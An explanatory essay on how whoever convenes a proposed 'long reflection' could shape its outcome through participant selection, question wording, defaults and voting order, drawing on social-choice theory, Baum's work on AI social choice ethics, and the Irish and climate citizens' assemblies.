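# Agenda-setting power in a long reflection

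## What the long reflection is and who would organize it

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would work out what it values before doing anything it cannot undo, such as settling other star systems. Its best-known proponents are the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, a movement concerned with how people can do the most good with the resources they have. MacAskill described the idea in interviews in 2018, and Ord took it up in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

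A discussion on that scale would need a convener, some person or body to decide who takes part, what question they answer and which proposals they compare. Those decisions can affect the answer. Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting power" for the influence that comes from deciding which options a group considers and in what order it votes on them. A convener can have considerable agenda-setting power even if every participant votes freely and every count is honest. The extent of this power matters more in a long reflection than in an ordinary legislature, because a legislature can usually revisit a decision it regrets, while the purpose of a long reflection is to prepare decisions that nobody can reopen.

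### The proposal

Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. In the first, humanity reaches what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. The second is the long reflection, and in the third humanity acts on the reflection's conclusions. Ord would not halt everything in the meantime, but he wants humanity to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of its aims before each bold step that might fix a large part of its future. His examples include genetically improving human biology and letting people take on new biological forms. He likens the first two phases to designing a constitution for humanity.

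MacAskill gave an early account of the long reflection in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, an interview from Wiblin and Harris (2018). He imagined a civilization far more intelligent and technically powerful than ours, with almost no risk of extinction. It would delay settling the stars while perhaps 10 billion people spent 10,000 years debating what is of value.

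MacAskill argues for waiting because thoughtful people have made serious moral errors. His example is Aristotle, who worked hard at moral questions and still thought slavery was justified, as a precondition for some people having good things in life. If someone that serious could be that wrong, people today probably hold views that their descendants will find abominable, and a civilization that expanded now would carry those mistakes with it. MacAskill would therefore keep as many options open as possible and commit only to changes that look good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world or a greater ability to empathize. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that good arguments do influence what people come to believe, but are "a weak force" among the many that act on a culture. The long reflection would let good arguments guide people's values before anyone locks a set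 of values in. Other pressures, including a convener's choices, can overwhelm those arguments.

No one knows how long the long reflection should last. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects many of the early statements. Hilary Greaves and co-authors suggest "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, MacAskill spoke of "a million years or something" in a second interview of 2018, and Ord's figure is "centuries (or more)". None of these figures comes from a calculation. MacAskill argues that the period would be proportionally short because humanity or its successors may last for billions of years. Ten thousand years is one part in 100,000 of a single billion, or about seven hours in a life of eighty years.

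The value of waiting also depends on who is in charge in the meantime. In an article that MichaelA excerpts, Lukas Gloor criticized the claim that humanity loses almost nothing by surviving first and leaving moral questions to its descendants. He argued that if careful, modest altruists end up in control, humanity will already have escaped most of the bad futures, but he did not think this was the most likely outcome.

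In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) now treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", his word for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future without having settled what that future is. He no longer insists that the reflection be long, and says that if superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every domain) makes thinking abundant, it "might not need to last very long in calendar time". One condition he lists for a viatopia is "Structuring collective deliberations so that better arguments and ideas win out over time."

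Someone would have to do that structuring. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. The only solution he could see was an account of how to deliberate that is convincing enough for everyone to end up accepting it. This is a serious difficulty for any convener, who has to design the discussion before the participants share a standard for judging it. Another commenter, David Mathers, noted that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth.

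### A convened process or a dispersed debate

Ord reasons by "casting humanity as a coherent agent", so he can describe what humanity would do without saying who would organize the long reflection. MacAskill said in 2018 that how to set it up was "a super important" question and still at an early stage. The term "long reflection" could refer to two rather different things.

One form of the long reflection is a centrally organized process, something like a constitutional convention for the whole world. It ends in a decision, and a convener has to settle who the members are, what rules they follow, how they decide, and what happens if they cannot agree.

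The other is an open-ended public debate with no membership list or final vote, in which views shift as people argue and watch how others live. MacAskill's 2026 essay mentions several similar designs. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", many communities pursue their own visions, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its vision on another. MacAskill's own "morally exploratory world" relies on individual free choice to let the best societies win out over time. In his second 2018 interview, he described a more extreme version, in which each of ten billion living people receives a ten-billionth of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and can trade with the others. He thought this would turn out fairly well, though many owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one.

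A dispersed debate needs fewer central decisions, but it still needs some. Somebody must decide which actions count as irreversible and therefore have to wait, and somebody must stop people who go ahead anyway. In Nozick's scheme, an authority has to judge what counts as imposing a vision and protect those who want to leave. The ten-billionths scheme needs a rule for the first division and a way to enforce it, a point on which MacAskill was unsure. If humanity ever takes a common step that commits everyone, the debate has to produce a single yes or no, which requires much of the organization of a convention. The rest of the discussion therefore mainly concerns the convened form, where the choices are easiest to see.

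### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, called the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". He argues that many small local choices correlate across people and over time, and within a few decades often add up to social changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than guarding against a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks such a system could fairly be called a world government.

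He also expects people to grow used to a static world of debate about values, and many to come to think it proper, even ideal. If ending the period requires a strong consensus, a small group could veto the change, and the period might never end. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, raised similar doubts in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. He argued that only authoritarian institutions could keep people from acting in their own interest for that long, and that a humanity able to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would have little reason to stop.

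*The Precipice* contains a partial reply. Ord expects that existential security would need only "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", enough to keep actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he warns that a world government with a single point of control could itself lock in bad values. His test for the reflection also applies to particular bold actions and leaves most change alone. But this does not address Hanson's first point, because a treaty that keeps one country from building a weapon has no effect on many small choices that drift in the same direction. Either someone polices that drift during the reflection, which requires the power Hanson fears, or some irreversible change happens while the debate goes on. MacAskill's later view that the period could be short reduces the problem, since there would be less time for drift or habit, but somebody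 would still have the power to decide when the period is over.

### What the convener decides

Convening a long reflection involves seven powers. The convener chooses the participants and words the question they are to answer. It lists the options and sets the order in which the group votes on them. It controls the framing through the briefing materials, the witnesses and the sequence in which people hear the arguments. It decides who may put forward a new proposal once discussion has begun. It also sets the end date, which affects what people will accept as time runs out. One body could hold all seven powers, or several could share them. In 2018 MacAskill suggested that AI systems might supply moral arguments while people keep the final judgement. That arrangement would give whoever instructs the systems more power over the framing.

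This would matter less if everyone came to agree. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Arden Koehler asked Ord whether the long reflection wouldn't simply look like politics. Ord answered that it should aim for a consensus that people would still endorse in a thousand years, and should not be a battle settled by the current balance of power. He called this a very high standard. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge if there is a moral truth to find, but allowed that some disagreements might never go away and that humanity might have to compromise. A group that still disagrees needs a rule for deciding, and majority voting is an obvious candidate.

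### Voting over three plans

Suppose three equal-sized groups have to choose among three plans for space. Under plan A, humanity settles it according to a common scheme. Under plan B, separate communities divide it among themselves. Under plan C, humanity leaves it alone. The groups rank the plans as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
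| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Any two groups together form a majority. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. In pairwise votes, then, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which is called a majority cycle. This makes it difficult to treat humanity as a single coherent agent, because the majority has no consistent ranking even though each group does.

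A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, is an option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. The table has no such option, but it would have one if group 3 ranked the plans C, B, A. B would then beat A with the votes of groups 2 and 3, and it would still beat C with those of groups 1 and 2. Whether a Condorcet winner exists therefore depends on the participants' preferences, and it greatly affects how much a convener can do.

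With more than two options, the group also needs a procedure. Under an amendment procedure, it votes on two options, drops the loser and puts the winner against the next option until one is left. Under a successive procedure, it votes yes or no on one option at a time and adopts the first to win a majority. The default is whatever happens if no option passes. In a long reflection, the default might be that the reflection continues, so Hanson's endless debate could come about without anyone voting for it. For now, we can assume that all three groups prefer any of the plans to the default.

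The result also depends on how people vote. Sincere voters choose the option they prefer in each pair and ignore later votes. Far-sighted voters choose based on the final outcome each option will lead to.

Under the amendment procedure, the group might first vote between A and B, then between the winner and C. If everyone votes sincerely, A beats B and then loses to C, so the group adopts C. (A different order would produce a different winner.) Far-sighted voters work backwards from the second vote. They can see that A would lose to C and B would beat it, so the first vote is effectively a choice between C and B. Group 1 prefers A to B, but it also prefers B to C, so it votes for B along with group 2. B wins both rounds, and group 1 gets its second choice instead of C, its last.

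The successive procedure, with the order still A, B, C, takes a yes-or-no vote on each plan in turn until one passes. Such a vote doesn't offer a pair of plans to compare, so sincere voting here means that a group votes yes only if the plan is its favourite among those still available. A fails with one group's support, and B then passes with the support of groups 1 and 2. Far-sighted voters see that rejecting A would lead to B, so groups 1 and 3, which prefer A to B, pass A at once.

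So the same preferences and the same order of plans can produce any of the three outcomes, depending on the procedure and on how far ahead people look. Looking ahead requires each group to know the other groups' rankings and the votes still to come, which would be hard in a long reflection because participants would still be working out their own rankings.

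## Choosing the participants, the question and the default

The example of the vote over plans for space started with three groups of equal size, three plans, and a default that everyone disliked. In a real long reflection, a convener would have to choose the participants, the plans and the default before anyone voted. If the convener admitted fewer people from group 1, or left plan B off the list, the result could change even though nobody had changed their mind.

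### Whose values count, and how to combine them

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) examines proposals for an AI that would follow society's combined ethical views instead of its designers' own. One of them is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, a very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they could think as well as it can, and then act on that. This is rather like a long reflection that a machine carries out on humanity's behalf.

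Baum objects that society has no single combined view for the AI to discover. The AI's findings will depend on three decisions: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine many people's values into one view that can guide a decision (aggregation).

Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI or to society, because the way a process handles the three questions depends on how someone first set it up. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. The convener of a long reflection could similarly let the participants vote on whether to admit others, but somebody would still have to choose who casts that vote.

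This shows that a convener has to pick a starting point, but not that the starting point determines the conclusion. If any reasonably open group would end up admitting the same outsiders, the first membership list would matter much less. Baum accepts that aggregation stops mattering when everyone agrees, though he thinks nobody can count on that in advance. Large crowds may give better answers than a few designers, but this doesn't help much, because someone needs a standard for "better" and the crowd can't supply it without circularity.

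How participants' views are measured can matter as much as who participates. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, which found discount rates from −6% to infinity. (At a rate of 5% a year, a benefit next year is worth about 5% less than the same benefit today. A negative rate makes later benefits worth more, and an infinite rate makes them worth nothing.) Some of the spread comes from what the researchers asked about, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to differences in method. A long reflection would have to weigh living people against people in the far future, so a convener could influence the answer by choosing how to ask the question.

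Proponents of a long reflection want to measure what people believe after thinking for a long time. Someone has to decide whether people reflect alone or in groups, for how long, and what to do with contradictions that remain. Yudkowsky favours group discussion because he expects it to make people nicer. Baum is less sure, since groups are prone to groupthink and favour their own members, and much of the best moral philosophy came from people who worked largely alone.

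Baum also doubts that reflection always improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful argument that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks common sense does better on this question. Only people who already reject Benatar's conclusion will find this example persuasive, and a defender of the long reflection could reply that it is meant to reach uncomfortable conclusions. Still, a convener who counts considered views instead of initial ones has made a moral choice that some participants will dispute.

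Combining people's preferences raises problems beyond majority cycles. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. To apply this, a convener would have to compare how strongly different people feel, including people who hold values they refuse to trade for anything. The way people are grouped also affects how much weight each person has. Each American state has two senators regardless of its population, which gives people in small states more weight. A world convention with one vote per country would do the same for people in small countries.

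### Future people, animals and digital minds

A long reflection is supposed to settle matters that affect far more beings than the people alive at the time. Baum notes that Earth should remain habitable for perhaps a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber the living. Future people can't vote or answer a survey, and proxies who speak on their behalf may be the only way to include them.

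If each future person gets one vote, cast by a proxy, the proxies would outvote everyone alive, and the important decision would be who appoints them. A convener could avoid this by reserving a third of the seats for proxies, but it would then have to defend that share. It would also have to say which future people it means. Plan A, which settles space under a common scheme, could bring enormous numbers of people into existence, while plan C, which leaves space alone, would not. Counting the people who would exist only under plan A would give that plan a large block of supporters.

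Baum describes a similar case with posthumans, people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer ordinary humans. If present humans would rather stay as they are, posthumans may come into existence only if someone gives them standing before they exist. Choosing the participants then comes close to deciding whether posthumans will exist.

Animals exist already, but they are hard to consult. Researchers who watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain have to make sweeping assumptions about what the results mean. Baum considers robots that manage livestock, which might continue or worsen the abuses of factory farming if they learned their values from humans alone. Robots that also learned from the animals might treat them better, and might even conclude that the animals should go free. A rule of one vote per individual looks absurd once it extends to bacteria, so a convener might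 give less weight to less sophisticated minds. But that weighting would also give humans less weight than any more sophisticated AI.

Digital minds create a further problem because they can be copied. In a population of 10 billion that includes 100 million digital minds, the digital minds would hold a majority after doubling seven times, to 12.8 billion, if everyone else's number stayed the same. In the cycle over the three plans, group 1 would only need to slightly more than double in size for plan A to beat both of the others, and the cycle would disappear.

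A convener could deny copies the vote, but Baum compares excluding minds merely because they would win to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. Another option is to let all the copies of one mind share a single vote, though this would be unfair to copies that have since grown into different individuals. The convener could also close the electoral roll on a certain date, but that would encourage people to make copies before the deadline.

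Such incentives matter more the longer a reflection lasts. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers people who deliberately try to influence the three decisions. They could even change the makeup of society, through fertility policy or, at the extreme, genocide. If a reflection lasts several centuries and everyone alive has a vote, anyone who can affect who is alive can affect the result.

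### A take-it-or-leave-it proposal

Even when everyone accepts the membership and the method of counting, a convener can have a great deal of power if only it may make proposals. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed this power in votes on public budgets. Their typical agenda setter is an official such as a school superintendent, who believes in the service she runs and wants to spend as much on it as possible. She proposes one figure, which voters can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, a default takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

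In a simple version of the model, the options lie on a line from 0 to 100. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closer to it. The median voter's ideal point is m, with half the other voters on each side. That makes m the Condorcet winner, so it would win if anyone could make proposals.

Now suppose that only the agenda setter can propose, that the default q is below m, and that she wants more than m. She proposes some point y above q. A voter prefers y to q if her ideal point is above the midpoint between them, (q + y)/2. Romer and Rosenthal assume that a voter who is indifferent votes yes, so the proposal passes as long as the midpoint is no higher than m. That means

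(q + y)/2 ≤ m, or y ≤ 2m − q.

The setter can therefore obtain anything up to 2m − q. If m is 50, she can get 90 when the default, q, is 10, but only 60 when it is 40. A worse default gives her more because the voters will accept more to avoid it. With a default of 10 and a proposal of 90, the median voter ends up 40 points from their ideal whether the proposal passes or fails, and so gains nothing from the vote.

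The same reasoning applies to a setter who wants as little as possible. When the default is below the median, she makes no proposal and the default stands.

| Default (median voter at 50) | Result if the setter wants as much as possible | Result if the setter wants as little as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 |

The formula 2m − q holds only if voters dislike shortfalls and excesses equally. Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that as long as the default is below the median voter's ideal, raising it can lower the approved budget but can't increase it. If the default is at or above that ideal, a setter who wants a larger budget can't get more than the default.

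They give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and has to demolish it first. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a sum that every voter would prefer to reduce. Standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same size of new bridge whatever the state of the old one, provided a new bridge was worth building at all. The voter whose consent limits the department changes as the old bridge gets better, and isn't always the one with the median ideal.

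The model also led Romer and Rosenthal to question a reform that Congress was considering at the time. To cut waste, the reform would have required programmes to justify their whole budgets afresh every few years. But if most legislators were strongly against closing a programme, the threat of a zero budget could help the agency that ran it get more money.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows what every voter wants, that everyone votes, and that there is only one vote. Their later paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), considers uncertain turnout and a series of elections. Repeated votes would matter a great deal in a long reflection, because the participants can reconsider a rejection but not an irreversible step. They might hold out for a better offer, but a patient convener could keep making proposals until one passed.

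The convener of a long reflection might have the power to write both the proposal and the default. The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model can write only the proposal, because they assume that the law fixes the default.

### The Oregon school budgets

Oregon offered a way to test the model. School boards there could raise a certain amount of tax without asking anyone, but needed the voters' approval each year to spend more. Romer and Rosenthal give the amount, somewhat simplified, as

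default in year t = base × 1.06^(t − 1916),

where the base depended on what the district spent in 1916. By 1978, 62 years of growth at 6% would have multiplied the base by about 37. A district with a base of $10,000 could then raise about $370,000 without a vote, while a district with a base of zero could raise nothing.

This is useful for a test because the default varied widely between districts, didn't depend on their current spending, and couldn't be changed by the school boards. If the model is right, districts with a low base should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one, but if voters get what the median voter wants, the base should make no difference. Districts that spent heavily in 1916 may differ from the rest in wealth or population, so Romer and Rosenthal planned a statistical analysis that would allow for social and economic differences. Their 1978 paper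 shows how the power of a default could be measured, but it reports no estimates of how much Oregon's school boards gained from theirs.

### Possible defaults for a long reflection

A long reflection might have one of several defaults, and the model helps to compare them. Nobody has tested the model on anything like a long reflection, so the comparison only shows what would follow if participants voted as Romer and Rosenthal assume.

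One possible default is to leave the resources of space untouched. Suppose the participants are deciding how much of space to settle, from 0 to 100, and the median participant wants 50. With a default of 0, any proposal up to 100 will pass, so the agenda setter can get whatever amount she likes. If she wants none settled, she makes no proposal. In this example, the default gives the agenda setter complete control, even though it sounds cautious and keeps options open.

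Her power would be smaller if people were more content to wait. If the median participant wanted only 15, the setter could get no more than 30. If Hanson is right that people would grow used to an endless debate, a convener could extract less by threatening more delay, but people would also be less likely to ever end the debate.

The default could instead be that whoever controls the resources at the start keeps them unless the participants agree otherwise. The outcome can then range from no transfer to a complete one, depending on which convener sets the agenda. Let the scale now measure how much passes from these incumbents to everyone else, and suppose the median participant wants 80. If the incumbents control the agenda, they can keep everything by never allowing a vote, which political scientists call gatekeeping. If a setter from outside wants a complete transfer, she can get it, because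 the median participant would accept anything up to 2 × 80 − 0 = 160, and a complete transfer is only 100.

A right to amend proposals wouldn't necessarily help against a gatekeeper. It would let the participants change any proposal to 80, which would give the incumbents even more reason to keep proposals from coming to a vote. The participants would also need a way to force a vote.

Equal division is a third candidate, perhaps along the lines of MacAskill's ten-billionths scheme. The calculation is different here because each person cares about their own share of what is being divided. Suppose five participants will get 20 units each if they fail to agree. Under majority rule, the agenda setter needs two other votes, so she can offer 20 to each of two people, nothing to the other two, and keep 60. If the default were nothing for anyone, she could keep all 100. Equal division therefore limits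 her power but doesn't remove it. It protects everyone only if each person can also refuse to give up their share, for instance because a new division needs unanimous consent.

Equal division also raises the question of standing again, because someone has to decide who receives a share. If each digital copy gets one, people can acquire more galaxies by making copies. If only people alive on a certain date get shares, future people receive only what those owners choose to leave them.

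### Ireland's Citizens' Assembly

Nobody has convened a long reflection, but several governments have convened citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public hear evidence, discuss an issue and make recommendations. The assemblies' records often show who made each decision about the agenda. To know whether a decision changed the conclusion, we would need another assembly that differed only in that decision, and national assemblies have no such comparison group.

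The Irish assembly of 2016–18 is one of the best documented. The Dáil, the lower house of parliament, gave it five topics: abortion, an ageing population, fixed-term parliaments, the way the country holds referendums, and climate change (Farrell, Suiter and Harris 2018, *'Systematizing' constitutional deliberation*). Some came from the manifesto of Fine Gael, which led the government, and others reflected international pressure or coalition bargaining. Katherine Zappone, an independent politician whose support the minority government needed, made action on abortion a condition of joining it. Two other topics in the manifesto, including reform of the upper house, didn't make the list.

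The choice of topic seems to have affected the choice of participants. An earlier Irish convention, in 2012–14, had 33 politicians among its 99 ordinary members. The new assembly had none, and Farrell and colleagues think this was probably because many politicians wanted to avoid the issue of abortion. A market research company recruited 99 citizens to match the population by sex, age, social class and region. So many dropped out and were replaced that the total reached 152 over the assembly's 15 months.

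In early 2018 the organizers discovered that seven new members had joined without proper random selection. Some of the votes at the weekend they attended, on how to hold referendums, were so close that the organizers declared them uncertain. We don't know whether the seven changed any result, but this is a rare case where a mistake in choosing participants could plausibly have done so.

The assembly spent nine and a half days on abortion, four on climate change and one on fixed-term parliaments. Farrell and colleagues attribute this partly to the complexity of the topics and partly to budgets and political priorities. They think climate change deserved more time. A steering group of members agreed the programme, with help from an expert advisory group.

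The chair had a large part in writing the ballot on abortion. Article 40.3.3 of the constitution, inserted by the Eighth Amendment, severely restricted abortion. In April 2017 the members voted on it in stages, each depending on the last. Under the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 1*, a majority for keeping the article in full would have ended the process. The members voted against keeping it in full, and then had to choose between repealing it and replacing or amending it. In *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 3*, Laffoy (2017), the chair, told the members that she had prepared the draft with her secretariat, after consulting the expert group and with input from the steering group.

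The members changed these drafts. Donegal Daily's *Citizens Assembly vote to amend Ireland's abortion laws* (2017) reported that the final version of the third ballot included the rights of the mother after someone objected that the draft left them out. In that vote, 51 members wanted the constitution to leave abortion law to parliament, and 38 wanted it to deal with abortion directly. The draft of the last ballot listed eight possible grounds for abortion. The members' version had thirteen, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly add 'socio-economic reason'*.

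The organizers also gave the members a form for suggestions beyond the ballot, and TheJournal.ie's *Citizens' Assembly publishes additional recommendations on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) reported five extra recommendations based on the members' own opinions. So the chair controlled the first draft but not all the recommendations that resulted.

The most serious complaint concerned the choice between repeal and replacement. Amnesty International objected in *Organisation concerned at gaps in tomorrow's draft ballot paper options* that doubts about the legal effects of repeal had come up too late for proper debate. The members then voted 50 to 39 for replacing or amending the article. Donegal Daily also reported concern that a paper by a senior barrister, Brian Murray, had influenced this vote.

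If six people had switched sides, repeal would have won, so the late advice could have changed the result. But the members might have voted the same way without it, and Amnesty was not a neutral observer, because it had campaigned for repeal. The result may also have mattered less in practice than it seems, because in the next ballot the members recommended giving parliament the power to legislate, which Amnesty welcomed.

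In surveys by Farrell and colleagues, most members said that they could raise their views freely and had plenty of chances to speak. Their answers are good evidence about the discussions, but people can discuss a question freely without having had any say in choosing it.

Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, notes that Ireland's prime minister chooses the chair and secretary of the country's assemblies, and that some critics worry about chairs influencing the outcome through the experts they select. Officials who had worked on the assemblies told her and a colleague that the public already trusts civil servants to run other core institutions. Saintraint also credits chairs and secretaries with pressing for better random selection and for payment of members. Her account leaves little doubt that these officials have power, but nobody has confirmed that they have changed an assembly's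 conclusions.

### Climate assemblies

Conveners of climate assemblies have given members very different amounts of freedom. Pfeffer (2024), in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, compares them using documents and interviews with 14 people who had organized, commissioned, advised or studied such assemblies. In Finland, the government wrote 14 policy proposals and asked the members to assess them. The French convention was also initiated from above, on behalf of the president, but its members had a lot of freedom to develop their own ideas. They proposed changing the constitution to make ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature, a crime. They also asked the government to press for changes in the European Union, which went beyond what France could decide alone.

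Pfeffer thinks this freedom made the bolder French proposals easier to adopt. That's plausible, because members who spend their time assessing a government's proposals have less time to develop their own. But the two assemblies also differed in their members and their national politics, so the comparison can't show how much the remit mattered.

A broad remit also has drawbacks. Britain's climate assembly split its members into groups to cover more topics, and officials later doubted whether recommendations from such small groups represented the whole assembly. A German assembly on nutrition instead had a limit of nine proposals, to make its members discuss their priorities. Its rules also allowed minority statements in the final report, which let readers see what the majority rejected.

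The wording of the remit can rule out options without listing any. In a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė pass on advice that conveners should present a dilemma rather than sell a solution, avoid yes-or-no questions, and leave room for many different recommendations. "How should humanity divide up space?" would go against this advice because it assumes that humanity should divide it up. "What, if anything, should humanity do with space?" would leave plan C available. Experiments on framing show that even small changes of wording can affect people's answers.

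Experts are another source of influence. In the assemblies and similar bodies that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied, the organizers chose the experts and the reading material. Participants had the right to request information and invite speakers in only 35% of cases. Letting participants choose the agenda wouldn't remove this influence entirely. Pfeffer reports that experience in Denmark suggests citizens need expert information to choose an agenda well, and somebody has to select those experts too. Scotland's climate assembly addressed the problem differently, by having people from different political and social groups work out the agenda together.

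An assembly's influence is easy to overestimate when its recommendations match what a government later does. A German civil-society organization held a climate assembly before a national election, hoping to affect the next government's programme. The coalition agreement contained many of the same ideas, but people involved told Pfeffer that the parties had already agreed on them. A convener's influence over an assembly is just as easy to overestimate, because members who recommend what the convener wanted may have wanted it all along.

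Whoever convenes an assembly can also decide not to hold one, or to ignore what it produces. Ireland's government had promised to respond to every recommendation of the 2016–18 assembly, but by October 2018 Farrell and colleagues had seen no response on ageing, referendums or fixed-term parliaments. Saintraint wrote in January 2026 that the current Irish government was not convening assemblies and nobody else had the power to start one. East Belgium has tried to fix this by having a permanent body of citizens, drawn by lot, choose the topics. Saintraint warns, however, that even permanent assemblies in Belgium depend heavily on politicians' support.

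## The order in which options and questions are voted on

A convener who has settled the participants, the question and the list of plans still has to put the plans in order. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues point out in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) that in parliaments the order may depend on the speaker or the government, on when each proposal arrived, or on a custom such as taking the most extreme proposal first and the status quo last. In the cycle over the three plans for space, the order decides which plan wins, even though these arrangements look like routine administration.

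### Three plans in three orders

As before, groups 1, 2 and 3 rank the plans ABC, BCA and CAB, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose the convener wants plan A, the common scheme for settling space, and the group uses the amendment procedure.

If everyone votes sincerely, she should bring A in last. B first beats C with the votes of groups 1 and 2, and A then beats B with the votes of groups 1 and 3. Plan C could have beaten A, but it is already out. She can make any of the plans win by bringing it in last, because the first vote always removes the only plan that could beat it.

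This order works against her if voters are far-sighted. They can see that A would beat B in the second vote but lose to C, so the first vote is effectively a choice between A and C. Groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so both vote for C in the first round, even though group 2 likes B best. C then beats A.

To get far-sighted voters to choose A, the convener has them vote between A and C first, then between the winner and B. A would beat B in the second vote, but C would lose to B. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between A and B, which A wins with the support of groups 1 and 3. Group 3 votes against C, its favourite, because if C won the first vote, B, its last choice, would win the second.

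| First vote | Enters last | Winner with sincere voters | Winner with far-sighted voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| A against C | B | B | A |
| B against C | A | A | C |

A convener who doesn't know how people will vote takes a risk when she sets the order. If she shares group 1's ranking, bringing A in last gives her either her favourite or her least favourite plan. Bringing B in last is safer, since she gets A or B whichever way people vote. Research on legislatures gives her little guidance. Bredereck and colleagues cite one study that found strategic voting in the US Congress and another that found successful insincere voting to be very rare in Norway's parliament. She would have to guess less if she could change the order as the votes came in.

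Under the amendment procedure, the convener cannot defeat a Condorcet winner by changing the order of votes. If voters are sincere, such a plan wins every vote it enters. If they are far-sighted, a majority always supports whichever choice leads to it. The order of votes under this procedure therefore gives the convener power only when majority preferences form a cycle.

### How a compromise can lose without a cycle

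The successive procedure is more open to this kind of control. Many European parliaments use it, including those of France, Germany, Ireland and Spain. Britain, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and the US Congress use the amendment procedure. Bredereck and colleagues note that under the successive procedure with sincere voting, a Condorcet winner is certain to win only if it is one of the last two options on the agenda.

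This happens because an option passes only if a majority prefers it to every option still to come. A compromise may be nearly everyone's second choice but few people's first. Suppose group 3 ranks the plans C, B, A, so that B is the Condorcet winner. If the group votes on B first, only group 2 says yes, because groups 1 and 3 are waiting for their favourites. A then fails because only group 1 supports it, and C wins. Two-thirds of the participants would have chosen B over C, but they never voted between the two.

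B would have won if the group had voted on it second or third. A majority prefers B to each of the other plans, so any plan voted on before B would fail, and B would then have at most one rival left. A convener who wants C therefore only has to put B, the compromise, to a vote first, which she could easily present as a courtesy to its supporters.

Far-sighted voters would stop the convener. Group 1 would see that rejecting B leads to C, its last choice, and would vote for B along with group 2. Her power here comes from people rejecting an option in the hope of a better one without considering which option will win instead.

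The Irish assembly similarly voted in stages on the constitution's abortion article. People who wanted to repeal the article and people who wanted to replace it could vote together against the existing text before they had to vote against each other.

### Calculating a winning order

A convener with three plans can try every order by hand. Twenty plans can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, but she doesn't need to try them all. For each procedure, Bredereck and colleagues give a fast method that finds an order that makes her favourite win, if one exists. The methods assume that everyone votes sincerely and that she knows everyone's full ranking.

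For the successive procedure, the convener builds the order from the back. She puts her favourite last, then looks for an option that would fail if it came just before her favourite, because no majority prefers it to everything behind it. She puts that option in front and repeats the search. If at some stage every remaining option would pass, no order can give her what she wants. In the example with a compromise, a convener who wants C starts with C. Only group 1 prefers A to C, so she can put A in front. Only group 2 prefers B to both of the others, so B can go in front of A. This gives the order B, A, C, which produced her win.

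For the amendment procedure, the convener works out which option would win each pairwise vote. Her favourite can win under some order if and only if it belongs to the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside the set. (A Condorcet winner is a top cycle with one member.) The political scientist Nicholas Miller identified this set, and Bredereck and colleagues later added a quick way to find the order. The convener arranges the top cycle in a loop in which each option beats the next, starting with her favourite. She then introduces the options in reverse, so that each new option beats the survivor of the previous vote and her favourite enters last.

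With n voters and m options, the number of basic steps grows roughly in proportion to n × m² for the successive procedure and n × m² + m³ for the amendment procedure. For 1,000 participants and 20 options, each requires about 400,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

People's rankings are much harder for the convener to obtain than the computing power. When she knows the rankings only in part, finding out whether her favourite could possibly win is NP-complete under either procedure, so no known method is fast in every large case, although the problem is manageable when there are few options. Participants in a long reflection would therefore become easier to steer through the voting order as their views settled, especially if the convener polled them before announcing it.

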